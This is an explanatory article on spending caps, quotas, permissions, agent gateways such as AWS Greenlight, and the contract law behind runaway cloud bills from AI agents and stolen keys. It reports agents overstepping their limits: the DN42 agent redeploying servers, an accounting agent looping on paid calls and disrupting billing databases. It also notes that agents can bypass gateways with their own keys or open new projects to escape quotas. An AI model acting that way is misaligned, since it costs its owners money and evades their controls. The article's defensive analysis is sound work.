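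The model providers added their own limits in the same period. According to Baker, Anthropic released an interface for managing companies' spending limits on 2 July, and AWS added cost controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, on 6 August. Google added monthly caps to Gemini Enterprise on 26 August. On 22 July, OpenAI restored the hard limits on its API that it had removed earlier in the year. In between, customers who had relied on those limits to contain an agent did not have them. Baker sees this as a sign that sellers adjust caps to suit their own billing. However, Baker gives no evidence of OpenAI's reasons and works for a company that sells software for managing such spending.

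Some of these limits apply to a single run of an agent and others to a whole month, and each can prevent overspending that the other misses. A limit of $20 per run does not stop an agent that starts 100 runs and spends $2,000. Under a monthly limit of $2,000, one bad run on the first of the month can use up the allowance of everyone on the project. In June, OpenAI changed its limit for ChatGPT Enterprise from weekly to monthly. If the monthly amount is about four times the weekly one, a runaway process can now spend about four times as much before it stops.

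Baker also points out that each company can cap only what it sells. AWS, for example, cannot see what a customer spends on Gemini. A firm that sets a $500 cap with each of three providers therefore lets its agent spend up to $1,500 in total.

### The AWS billing error of July 2026

A cap that relies on wrong billing estimates can cut off a customer who has spent almost nothing. On 17 July 2026, AWS began showing customers inflated bill estimates. Dina (2026), in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*, reports that one user with $0.19 of charges the previous month received an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. Other estimates ranged from $126,000 to $2.5 trillion, and some customers saw figures above a quadrillion dollars, according to The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering* (2026).

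AWS traced the error to a configuration change in its bill computation system. The change stopped updates to the data that the system uses to match measured quantities to the units in the price list. In *AWS*, a Hacker News thread opened by nprateem, a commenter who described fixing a similar fault at AWS said that somebody had left out the unit for a price of about five cents per gigabyte, so the system charged five cents per byte. The July error affected only estimates, and AWS said that actual charges were correct.

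AWS's own safeguards failed, which matters for automatic caps. The wrong figures appeared at 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. An alarm detected them eight minutes later, but it neither stopped the billing process nor alerted an engineer. AWS learned of the problem from customers at 12:19 a.m., more than four and a half hours after the alarm. *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026), IsDown's collection of status updates, shows that AWS had paused new estimates by 3:52 a.m. and then tried to undo a recent change, which didn't help. According to the same source, the error ended at 6 a.m. on 18 July, over 34 hours after it began.

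AWS's budgets used the inflated figures and sent false alerts. Other companies' tools could not correct the figures if they relied on the same data. DoiT (2026), which sells one such tool, warned its customers about misleading costs and did not declare the problem resolved until 19 July.

It is not known whether any automatic budget actions fired. In its closing statement, AWS acknowledged false budget and anomaly alerts but did not mention actions. Nobody in the Hacker News thread reported one, although one commenter noted that an action to block uploads would have taken their platform down because of AWS's mistake. Budget actions respond to the same thresholds as the alerts, so it would be surprising if none had fired. A customer whose test server stopped that night may not have written about it.

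Some people did by hand what a cap would have done automatically. One commenter in that thread saw a bill of $233 million, panicked and wiped an entire setup with a $1 alert threshold. In *Ask HN*, another thread on the forum, mstolpm said they got a forecast of $3 billion against a $5 threshold, then disabled every access role and deleted all the other resources they knew of. When someone in that thread complained that AWS had no hard caps, another user replied that hard caps would have caused a global outage that day.

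AWS's new spend limits would have made such an error much worse if many customers had been using them. AWS would have stopped whole projects that had spent only a few cents, and it could have terminated the servers and deleted the custom models of customers who had chosen the harshest early control. Reactivating a project would also have been difficult because, under the rules in the guide, the new limit has to be at least the month's recorded spending. A customer with a false total of $2.5 billion would have had to approve a limit of that size or wait for AWS to correct its data.

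A check for absurd amounts would have caught most of these errors, but not believable ones such as the $13,034.40 shown to a commenter who had not used AWS for eight months. A better test compares the bill with a separate estimate, such as one based on the activity log. If the two differ widely, the cap should trigger only steps that the customer can easily reverse, such as refusing new servers. Reserving money in advance is also vulnerable to pricing errors, because the amount reserved depends on a price list. But a reservation system with a wrong price refuses new requests and leaves existing servers running.

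Bad data can also hide real spending. While AWS repaired its estimates, customers had no reliable total to help them spot a runaway agent. An agent that started when the error began and spent at the DN42 agent's average rate could have run up about $9,300 by the time AWS says the estimates were correct again.

### Which caps would have stopped the DN42 agent

The table compares the main caps as of the latest dates given above. "Off" means the customer has to set up the cap.

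| Cap | Scope | Default | Delay | At the limit | Would it have stopped the DN42 servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Spend Caps | One of four services in one project | Off | Minutes for AI services | Blocks the service until someone lifts the cap | No, it doesn't cover ordinary servers |
| AWS spend limits | One project | Off | Not stated, probably hours | Stops everything; deletes data after 90 days | Yes, but late |
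| AWS budget actions | Account permissions, or specific servers and databases | Off | Usually 8 to 12 hours between updates | Applies a policy or acts on the chosen resources | Partly |
| Amazon Braket limits | One quantum device | Off | None, checks first | Rejects the task | No |
| Azure spending limit (2025) | Subscriptions that run on credit | On | Not stated | Disables services | Only in an account that runs on credit |
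| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | Model use by a user or group | Set by administrators | Not stated | Administrators can block spending | No |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Model calls sent through it | Off | Tracks spending in real time | Blocks requests or switches model | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic limits | The company's own models | Varies by product | Not stated | Stops further use | No |

Only AWS's spend limits would have stopped the whole cluster in an ordinary paid account. In July, users were still complaining that AWS had no hard caps, so the DN42 operator probably could not have set one in May. If a $500 limit had taken effect 8 to 12 hours late, an agent spending $272 an hour would have used $2,700 to $3,800 of services before the servers stopped. That is about half the reported bill of $6,531, and the operator might have owed only $500 if AWS does stop charging at the limit.

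In May, the operator could have set a budget action to automatically apply a policy against new servers at $500. This would have stopped the repeated deployments after the same delay, but the servers already running would have kept costing money until the operator noticed.

A spending cap on the model could have stopped the agent, but the servers would have kept running and AWS would have kept charging for them. Without the model, the agent could not have deployed another template or deleted what it had already deployed. In an account with no limit on servers, cutting off the model at the wrong moment could disable the agent when nothing else was going to shut the servers down.

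Reserving money before each deployment would have worked best, but AWS didn't offer this for servers. With a $400 limit and one day's server costs reserved in advance, AWS would have started the first five servers, which cost roughly $300 a day, and refused the second set. The reservation would still not have covered traffic and other usage-based charges.

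## Permissions, quotas and approvals

Permissions, quotas and approvals can give account holders much of the protection of a reservation system. They block a request before the provider carries it out, so most of them don't depend on billing data.

| Control | Who sets it | When the check happens | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow role | Account holder | At every request | Any amount of a permitted action |
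| Short-lived credential | Account holder | At every request | Whatever happens before it expires, or after a renewal |
| Separate account for each agent | Account holder | No check of its own | Anything the rules for that account allow |
| Organisation-wide rule | Central administrators | At every request | Large numbers of permitted purchases |
| Service quota | Provider | When the agent asks for more than the quota allows | Anything the quota doesn't count |
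| Low starting limit | Provider | As usage builds up | Spending after the limit rises |
| Human approval | Account holder or operator | Before a purchase above a set price | Small purchases that add up, and careless approvals |

### Roles, credentials and accounts

A role is a set of permissions that software can take on while it works. An administrator might write a role that lets an agent start two types of server in one region and do nothing else. The provider refuses any request that the role doesn't allow. The agent gets an error message and can try another approach, but it can't change the role. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, told the company's annual conference that "an agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions", according to *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026).

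Roles usually limit which actions an agent can take, but not how many times it can take them. A role that lets an agent start one small server normally lets it start a thousand. Some permissions are dangerous even if the agent uses them only once. An agent that can edit roles can give itself more permissions, and one that can buy reserved capacity can commit its owner to three years of payments with a single request.

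Software that takes on a role receives a temporary credential, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. Weak or absent credentials accounted for 47.1 percent of cloud incidents in the first half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*, though that category covers more than stolen keys. An expiry date gives much less protection against a runaway agent, because the agent's software normally renews the credential for as long as the agent runs. The DN42 agent's key had an expiry date, but it was days away.

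InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account within the company's AWS organisation, a group of accounts under central control. The organisation's administrators can then forbid large servers and unused models in that account without disrupting anyone else. These rules override any permissions granted inside the account, so even an agent with full access there can't start a forbidden server. In the $14,000 theft, a rule that allowed only Haiku would have stopped the thieves from using the more expensive Claude models, though they could still have run up a bill on Haiku. The rules don't apply to the organisation's management account, so an agent should never run there.

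On 1 December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials. AWS has not explained how these identities will fit with existing roles, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent with its own identity and a broad role can still do everything the role allows. KBY Technologies also reports that Amazon Bedrock Gateway stops requests once a role reaches its dollar limit, so giving each agent a separate role would allow each to have its own model budget.

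### Quotas and starting limits

A service quota limits how much of a resource an account can use at once. For ordinary servers, AWS sets a separate quota in each region, measured in virtual processors. The provider sets quotas partly to protect its own capacity, and raises them for customers who ask. An agent with the right permission can also request an increase, so its role should exclude that permission.

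The five DN42 servers had 240 processors in total. If they ran in one region, as the plan suggests, the account's quota there was at least 240. A quota of 40 would have blocked even the first server, which had 48 processors.

Providers also give new accounts low limits, partly because they don't yet know whether the customer will pay. These limits can rise automatically, which seems to have happened to Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant. An attacker found a forgotten key in a project Davies had published and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill came to about $18,400, despite a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. According to a summary by Tech & Business, Google upgraded the account when its spending passed $1,000. If so, the attacker's own spending raised the cap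 before the account reached it. A limit that rises automatically with spending will rise whether the spending comes from a growing business, a thief or a runaway agent.

### What a server quota leaves out

Suppose an organisation-wide rule restricts an agent to servers with two processors, which cost $0.10 an hour each. That is about a twenty-fourth of the price of a DN42 server, which had 24 times as many processors. A quota allows N of these small servers at once in each region, and the agent can use R regions. The most it can spend on servers in an hour is

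**R × N × $0.10**

Running 20 servers in one region at $0.10 an hour each costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. If the agent can run 20 servers in each of ten regions, the cost rises to $20 an hour, so the organisation should also forbid regions the agent doesn't need.

Restrictions on the size and number of servers both matter. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the $14,000 theft, argues that an agent limited to small servers "caps its own damage", but this is true only if something also limits how many it can run, because 24 small servers cost as much as one large one.

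Even with both restrictions, the $2 covers only the servers. The table shows what the same agent could spend in one hour if it also had permission to create load balancers, call a model and send data to the internet. The server, load balancer and data prices are close to AWS's usual US rates, and the model price is $0.40 per request, as in the previous section.

| Charge | Assumed use in one hour | Cost |
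|---|---|---|
| Servers | 20 at $0.10 | $2 |
| Load balancers | 50 at $0.025 | $1.25 |
| Model calls | 1,000 at $0.40 | $400 |
| Outgoing data | 20 servers sending 1 gigabit per second each, at $0.09 per gigabyte | $810 |

The total is about $1,213, roughly 600 times the limit on server spending. Other quotas can limit the number of load balancers and the rate of model calls. Outgoing data is harder to limit because sending it requires no new request to the provider. The account holder can block the servers from the internet or allow only a few destinations, but this rules out jobs such as scanning a network.

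### The accounting agent

An agent can run up a large bill through model calls or other paid requests alone. Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, reported that an agent made over 15,000 calls to a paid service in under an hour and cost its owner about $50,000. These details are third-hand. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) took them from a Help Net Security article about their report.

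An unnamed global financial company used the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. In an incident that involved no attacker, the agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It repeatedly tried to correct the record, adding charges for more calls each time. It also had permission to change the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions before someone stopped it.

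The figures work out to at least four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. That price is over eight times the $0.40 for the model request, so each call must have processed a lot of text or used some other expensive service. Churchill doesn't specify which.

Read-only access to the databases would have protected the transactions but would not have limited spending, since the agent presumably had permission to make the calls. A limit on the number of calls would have helped more. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, imagines stopping the agent at call 200, when it would have spent about $670 at the average price. But the right limit is hard to choose in advance. Even a quota of 60 calls a minute would have allowed the agent to spend $12,000 an hour. Holding the loss to $1,000 an hour would have required a quota of five calls a minute, which may be too slow for a large company's ledger.

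A simpler rule would have suited this failure better. It would require the agent to stop and ask a person after the same tool has failed three times on the same record. This rule doesn't need a price and doesn't slow the agent down when the work is going well.

### Checking each action at a gateway

The software that enforces such rules should be out of the agent's reach. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises customers to enforce limits outside the agent's loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't switch them off. AWS sells a product for this, in which the agent reaches its tools through a gateway that checks every request against the customer's rules before passing it on. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

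In an example from AWS, an agent calls a refund tool to pay a customer $450. The gateway checks who sent the request, which tool and gateway it is for, and whether the amount is under $500. It allows this refund but would block one of $750.

Customers can write rules in ordinary English, and a language model translates them into Cedar, AWS's language for permissions. According to AWS, software then checks that each rule refers to real tools and looks for logical faults, such as a rule that permits everything or has conditions that can never be met. These checks won't detect that somebody typed $100,000 instead of $10,000, because a rule with either amount is valid.

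The gateway originally checked each request separately, so an agent with a $500 refund limit could issue a $450 refund a hundred times. An agent allowed to deploy a small cluster could also do so repeatedly, which is how the DN42 bill reportedly grew. AWS has since announced request rate limits and rules that take earlier actions into account, described in its *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

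### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, launched as a preview on 1 December 2026, checks the rules themselves before they take effect. AWS promises in a Chinese-language press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, that agents will always stay within set boundaries.

A language model drafts the rules from material the customer chooses, such as company procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. The customer's staff then approve the rules. AWS Greenlight looks for conflicts between rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. It also shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, enforces the rules. By default, the agent can use only the tools and network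 destinations the customer has approved.

The checking uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. A proof covers every case that the rules describe, rather than the particular cases that an ordinary test tries. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could call its tools. It can therefore find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email.

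Dickson also lists the limits given in AWS's documentation. The proof assumes that tools report their actions truthfully, so it fails if an identity check wrongly returns "verified". It covers only the gateway the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one. Some questions have no conclusive answer. Proving that a set of rules is consistent also doesn't show that the rules are right.

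The gateway limitation matters most for cloud spending. An agent that holds its own AWS key can bypass the rules, as with Cloudflare's gateway. A request to start servers also specifies their type and number but usually not their price, so a customer who wants to limit costs would have to write a rule that limits the type and number of servers.

Greenlight is untested in real use. Pogorelec names Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, a mortgage software company, among the businesses that plan to use it, but gives no results. AWS has yet to add support for groups of agents that work together. Writing the rules may also take more expertise than the promise of plain language suggests. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting firms that customers "need your help" to set up such tools (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

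### The cost of tight limits

A tightly limited agent finishes fewer tasks. If a job needs more memory than a small server has, an agent restricted to small servers will fail or waste hours on a workaround. Blocking everything by default also causes failures that the agent didn't cause. For example, if an administrator rebuilds a gateway under a new identifier, rules that name the old one stop matching, and the agent loses its tools until someone updates the rules.

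None of the sources measures how many tasks such limits prevent. AWS considers excessive restriction a mistake too, and recommends slowing an agent down as it nears a limit and stopping it only when a session has clearly gone wrong. Slowing an agent down suits work that can wait, but it only delays the loss if nobody checks the agent in the meantime.

Human approval lets an account holder permit an expensive action occasionally without always permitting it. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* that many companies go further and have people check each step. In defending Greenlight, Garman argued that small error rates matter because an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step has about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The exact figure is nearer 37 percent, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent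 and that the agent never corrects them.

Checking every step works badly. On the same numbers, a reviewer would approve 999 correct steps for every mistake, and at 30 seconds each, the 1,000 steps would take more than eight hours. The agent also has to wait for each approval, and *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that people who approve every action start to miss things. Bellamkonda cites no measurements, but the claim seems plausible for someone who has just approved several hundred steps.

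A price threshold reduces the number of approvals. If only purchases above $50 need approval, a person may see five requests a day instead of hundreds and have time to read them. The threshold should apply to the running total as well as to single purchases. AWS also recommends a review before anyone gives an agent an expensive new tool or a costlier model, which requires only one decision rather than a separate approval for every call.

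A server has no final price, so the reviewer needs to approve a number of servers and a time limit, such as five servers for six hours, after which the system deletes them. Repeating the deployment should need a new approval. The approval has to come before the servers start, which reportedly didn't happen in the DN42 case.

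## Who pays the bill and how disputes are settled

If no cap, quota or approval stops an agent in time, the account holder normally owes the cloud provider for everything the agent used. Standard contracts also make account holders pay for what a thief uses on their accounts. Providers sometimes reduce or cancel such bills, but mostly as a favour, and customers with similar losses report very different outcomes.

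### What customers agree to

In its customer agreement of 1 June, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, including activity by employees, contractors and other third parties. The only exception is for activity that AWS causes by breaching the agreement, which would be hard to prove after a theft. AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers protect their data but leaves them to configure and secure their own accounts. A customer whose key was stolen from a badly protected server would therefore struggle to hold AWS responsible.

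Google Cloud (2025) makes customers responsible for any use of their accounts and for the security of their passwords and API keys. A Google API key is a string of characters that software sends with each request so that Google knows which customer's project to bill. Customers must also try to stop unauthorised use and report it promptly once they know about it.

Microsoft's standard agreement is similar. As of 2025, it required customers to keep their credentials confidential and report possible misuse promptly. Microsoft limited its liability for a subscription service to what the customer had paid for that service in the 12 months before the incident.

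The table compares the AWS and Google terms that matter most in a billing dispute. Google's terms on liability and courts come from a slightly older version of its Google Cloud agreement.

| Term | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the account | Customer answers for all of it, unless AWS's breach caused it | Customer answers for any use |
| Deadline for disputing a charge | None in the agreement | The payment due date |
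| Refunds for billing errors | No specific clause | Only for Google's own errors, and only as credit |
| Withholding payment | Customer may not deduct a claim against AWS from the bill | No late interest on amounts the customer disputes in time |
| Provider's liability for damages | Up to 12 months' fees for the services involved | Up to 12 months' fees for the services involved |
| Customer's liability for charges | No limit | No limit |
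| Interest on late payments | Up to 1.5 percent a month | Up to 1.5 percent a month |
| Where US customers take a dispute | Arbitration or small claims court | Courts in Santa Clara County, California, for most customers |

Google's deadline gives a company that pays by invoice some time to check its bill, but card payers have less. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google's October 2026 terms require card payers to pay at the end of the billing period or whenever Google charges them. Read literally, this leaves no time to dispute a charge that Google collects overnight. Google reviews complaints from people whose cards it has already charged, but a customer who complains late may have no contractual right to a review.

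The refund clause covers billing inaccuracies that Google caused, so it may not cover charges from a stolen key, even if the customer complains promptly. A bill for 10,000 images is accurate if a thief used the key to generate that many.

The liability limits favour the provider. If a fault at AWS had helped the thieves who spent $14,000 in one day in the three-person agency's account, AWS would owe at most about $180 in damages, based on the agency's usual bills of up to $15 a month. The agency's own liability for usage charges has no limit. It could try to avoid the cap by arguing that it never owed the $14,000, rather than claiming damages. For customers in the European Union, AWS lifts the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

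Google tightened its terms on 2 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). It could already charge customers more often, or make them buy credits in advance, if it saw a risk of non-payment or dishonesty. It can now also do this to customers who try to avoid fees or get around usage limits. The new terms also let Google suspend customers who pay by bank transfer or another slow method if it reasonably sees a risk that they won't pay.

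In October, Google extended its list of forbidden uses to cover "AI Agents", according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. Customers may not use them to avoid fees or usage limits. An agent that hits a quota might well open a second project to finish its task, and its owner could then face a larger bill and be in breach of contract.

### When a program's order binds its user

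Contracts like these build on general rules about who is responsible for what a program does. The main US source of these rules is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract under the act even if no human knew what either was doing.

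An AI agent that orders servers from AWS fits this description closely, since AWS's ordering system is also a program. UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed newer systems in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under the Model Law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

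The Model Law also has a rule for surprises, and it is the most promising one for the owner of a runaway agent. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

A cloud provider would dispute the second condition, since it receives a valid order and knows nothing about the customer's plans. But its anomaly detector may have flagged the unusual spending. In Fahnle (2026), *~$4,368 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a historically-leaked client-side key*, a Google customer reports that Google's detector showed expected spending of about $12 for 27 April and actual spending of about $4,368. A thief caused that spike, but a runaway agent could produce one just as large. After such an alarm, the provider's claim that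 it didn't know would be much weaker. This argument would work best for charges made after the alarm, but most of the money may already be gone by then.

### Testing the DN42 operator's argument

The DN42 operator claimed that the agent's mistake justified a refund. That claim makes more sense against AWS than against the network's volunteers, but it would probably fail against AWS too.

Under UETA and the Model Law, the agent's orders count as the operator's, and AWS's contract covers all activity under the account. If customers could claim a refund whenever no human had checked an order, AWS couldn't rely on any order from a customer's software. According to InfoQ, the operator gave the agent full access to AWS and a deadline, so the bill also resulted from a human decision.

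Under general US contract law, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption can escape the contract if enforcing it would be unconscionable, or if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But this doesn't help a party who accepted the risk in the contract, and AWS's clause on account activity appears to put that risk on the customer.

A Singapore case shows how hard it is to prove what a company knew when software did its trading. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades with a program owned by B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to, and that what B2C2 knew depended on what the programmer who wrote its software knew. By the same reasoning, the DN42 operator would have to show that the people who built AWS's ordering system knew customers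 would deploy the same template repeatedly by mistake. The court relied on the fact that B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. Language models don't always do this, so another court might treat an AI agent differently.

UETA has its own rule on errors, which a contract cannot remove. It lets an individual cancel an error made while dealing with a company's automated system, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The DN42 operator would struggle to use this rule, because the agent made the error and had already used the servers.

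The operator's better arguments concern AWS's conduct. AWS probably offered no spending cap at the time, and its billing data typically arrived hours late. These arguments don't entitle the operator to a refund, but they give AWS a reason to be generous. AWS reduced the bill by 71 percent, though its reasons are unknown.

### Where unfair-terms law might help

Consumers in some countries can challenge unfair contract terms. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind individuals acting outside their trade or profession if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. British law applies much the same test.

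A consumer could argue that a contract is unbalanced if it makes them pay without limit for a thief's purchases but caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. The argument is weaker when the consumer's own agent placed the orders. Courts generally can't use these rules to decide whether a clearly stated price is too high, and a bill for 30 servers at the published rate is mostly a matter of price. The provider may also reply that the customer opened the account for business. A hobbyist who joins DN42 for fun could rebut that more easily than a freelance developer.

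Australian law protects many small businesses, as well as consumers, from unfair contract terms. In November 2023, Google Cloud changed several clauses to comply with it, including those on billing and payment disputes. AWS promises Australian consumers and small businesses 30 days' notice of contract changes that would seriously disadvantage them. But none of the customers whose disputes are described here reports using the law to win a refund.

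The customer's country also determines where a dispute is heard. Google's *Regional Modifications* replace the clauses on governing law and disputes according to the customer's billing address, so the California clause may not apply to a customer in Madrid.

### A contractor's agent and a thief's script

When a contractor's agent overspends in a client's account, AWS treats anything the client permitted or helped the contractor to do as the client's own action. AWS also lets customers share private keys with subcontractors, so the contractor's access may be proper.

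The client has to pay AWS and then seek the money from the contractor. If the agent runs 38 unnecessary servers over a three-day weekend at $2 an hour each, the bill is $5,472. To recover it, the client has to show that the contractor broke their agreement or failed to take reasonable care. The contractor can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, since UETA and the Model Law treat the agent's orders as the contractor's own. But the contractor may argue that the client issued a credential with no limit on servers. A sentence in their contract would prevent most of this dispute, for example by making the contractor pay any cloud costs above $500 that the client hasn't approved in writing.

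A software company whose customers run agents in its cloud account can bill a customer for the costs of that customer's agents only if the company's own terms allow it.

If someone steals a cloud key, the general law on attribution favors the account holder. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic message counts as a person's only if it was that person's act. A valid key is evidence that it was, but proof of theft can rebut this. The provider's contract still requires the account holder to pay. US law limits what cardholders owe when a thief uses their card, but a thief with a cloud key doesn't use the card. The provider charges it under the account holder's standing permission.

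An account holder has a stronger complaint if the provider helped make the key dangerous. Many Google customers say this happened to them.

### How old Google keys came to open Gemini

For years, Google told customers to put their Maps keys in the public code of their websites. A visitor's browser needs the key to load the map, so anyone who inspects the page can copy the key. This did little harm while the key worked only for cheap services such as Maps.

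Joe Leon, a researcher at the security company Truffle Security, told the IT news site The Register that Google began allowing Maps keys to work with its Gemini models about three years ago (Johnson (2026), *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*). Truffle Security had publicly warned in February 2026 that Maps keys were no longer safe to share.

A company creates a key for Maps, leaves it unrestricted and publishes it on its website. Later, a colleague who may not know the key exists switches on Gemini in the same Google project, perhaps to try it out. The old key now works for Gemini too, without any change to the key or the website. A thief who uses automated scanners to collect keys from public web pages can then find this one and use it to generate images and video at the company's expense.

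Fahnle's case shows how long a leaked key can remain a risk. Fahnle created the key in 2022, and the company had used it only for Safe Browsing, a Google service that checks for dangerous websites. In October of that year, a former employee put the key in a public JavaScript file. Other work on the website happened to remove the file about 18 months before the theft. Fahnle believes a scanner had already copied the key by then, so removing the file didn't help. Only revoking the key would have made the copies useless.

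Rod Danan, who runs the job-interview preparation company Prentus, told Johnson that he had followed Google's instructions when he published his Maps key. His Google bill had never exceeded $50 a month. In March, he received an alert for $3,000, and Google charged another $5,000 within about five minutes while he looked for the cause. The total reached $10,138, almost all of it for Gemini images and Veo 3 videos.

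Google told Johnson that the problem affects the whole industry and that most cases come from customers leaking their credentials, for example in public code repositories. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Danan's complaint. He published something that Google had told him was safe to publish, and Google later made it more powerful, so he wasn't careless in the way that a customer who publishes a secret password is. Developers and researchers told Johnson that thousands of accounts are in the same position.

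Customers can close this gap themselves by restricting each key to the services it needs and keeping Gemini in a separate project. Someone who obtains a key restricted to Maps can't use it to generate video.

### Google's automatic tier increases

Many of the victims thought a spending limit protected them. Google sorts Gemini customers into tiers with different limits. According to Johnson, Google can raise a $250 limit to $100,000 without asking once the account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) also reports limits that rose as high as $100,000 during thefts.

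The $1,000 threshold is low for a long-standing customer. Someone who pays Google $50 a month reaches it after 20 months, even if they have never wanted to spend $100,000. A thief's spending also counts, as seems to have happened in Jesse Davies's case. If the account holder has spent $900, the thief's first $100 qualifies the account for a limit 400 times as high.

Google may also raise the balance at which it charges the customer's card. This billing threshold is not a spending cap, because usage continues after each charge. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a bill of about $14,000 on an account that belongs to a family tyre shop in Brazil. On 10 June, Google charged the account 2,000 reais, or about $400, at 12:22 p.m., and the account's owner says the threshold began to rise four minutes later. During a theft, card payments can succeed simply because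 nobody has blocked the card yet, so they don't prove that the customer is able to pay.

Isuru Fonseka's bill came to $17,000 after Google automatically raised the limit on his $250 tier. Google reimbursed Fonseka and Danan after The Register published their stories, but told the site that it would keep raising limits automatically. This policy prevents outages for fast-growing businesses, but Google could ask customers before raising a limit from $250 to $100,000. A growing business could approve the increase with one click, while a thief with only an API key could not.

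### Disputing a charge

An account holder who discovers a runaway bill should first stop the spending. If an agent is responsible, that means revoking its credential before deleting its servers, or it may simply start new ones. After a key theft, Fahnle did the following within hours:

- deleted the stolen key and switched off the Gemini API in the affected project
- switched off other services that the project didn't use
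- began replacing the credentials in all other projects
- asked the bank to freeze the payment card

Freezing the card stops further payments, but the debt to the provider remains. It may also cause payments for legitimate services to fail.

Account holders also need to save evidence. Fahnle kept a chart of requests made with the stolen key, which showed more than three years of low, steady use and then a vertical spike. A cost breakdown showed that all the disputed spending went on image, video and speech models, which the project had never used. Fahnle also kept Google's alert and the times of each step taken to stop the theft. The owner of a runaway agent would need different evidence, such as log entries showing that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template.

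The next step is to open a case with the provider. A reply to Fahnle on Google's developer forum confirmed that the support page in the Google Cloud console is the right place to dispute unauthorised charges. A customer with a stolen key may have two cases, as Fahnle did, one with the security team and one with the billing team. Giving each team the other's case number helps, because the security team may already have evidence that the billing team needs. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a customer who disputed $1,900 cited Google's own notice that it had suspended the project over activity consistent with hijacking.

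The investigation can take weeks. In *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill*, a customer describes revoking the key, taking down the application and filing an appeal after a theft in April. The correspondence seemed to be heading toward a credit, but Google then said a specialised team would answer within 24 hours. More than ten days and at least three reminders later, the customer had received no meaningful answer. The customer asked Google to put the disputed amount on hold, not to charge it again and not to send it to debt collectors. Other customers should make the same requests in their first message, before the due date, because Google's terms exempt disputed amounts from late interest only if the customer files in time.

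Even customers with clear proof of theft may not get a refund. *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)* reports that Google confirmed the unauthorised use but refused to return the money. This is consistent with Google's terms, which make the customer responsible for any use of the account. In Danan's case, by contrast, Google initially said it had found no evidence of fraud.

A provider may reduce a bill with a goodwill credit, without admitting fault. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, Wang, a student, describes training a language model on old chats. Wang expected the job to cost $150 to $200, which $300 in free credits would have covered, and had set a budget alert at £5. The bill was £11,550, and the alert arrived several hours after Wang had found the charge. Google waived 75 percent, leaving £2,887.72, or about 16 months of Wang's disposable income. Wang asked for a larger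 reduction, but support said its decision was final.

Google waived three quarters of Wang's bill even though no theft was involved. Providers can therefore choose to help customers whose own jobs run up large charges, although the contract gives these customers even weaker grounds for disputing a bill than it gives theft victims.

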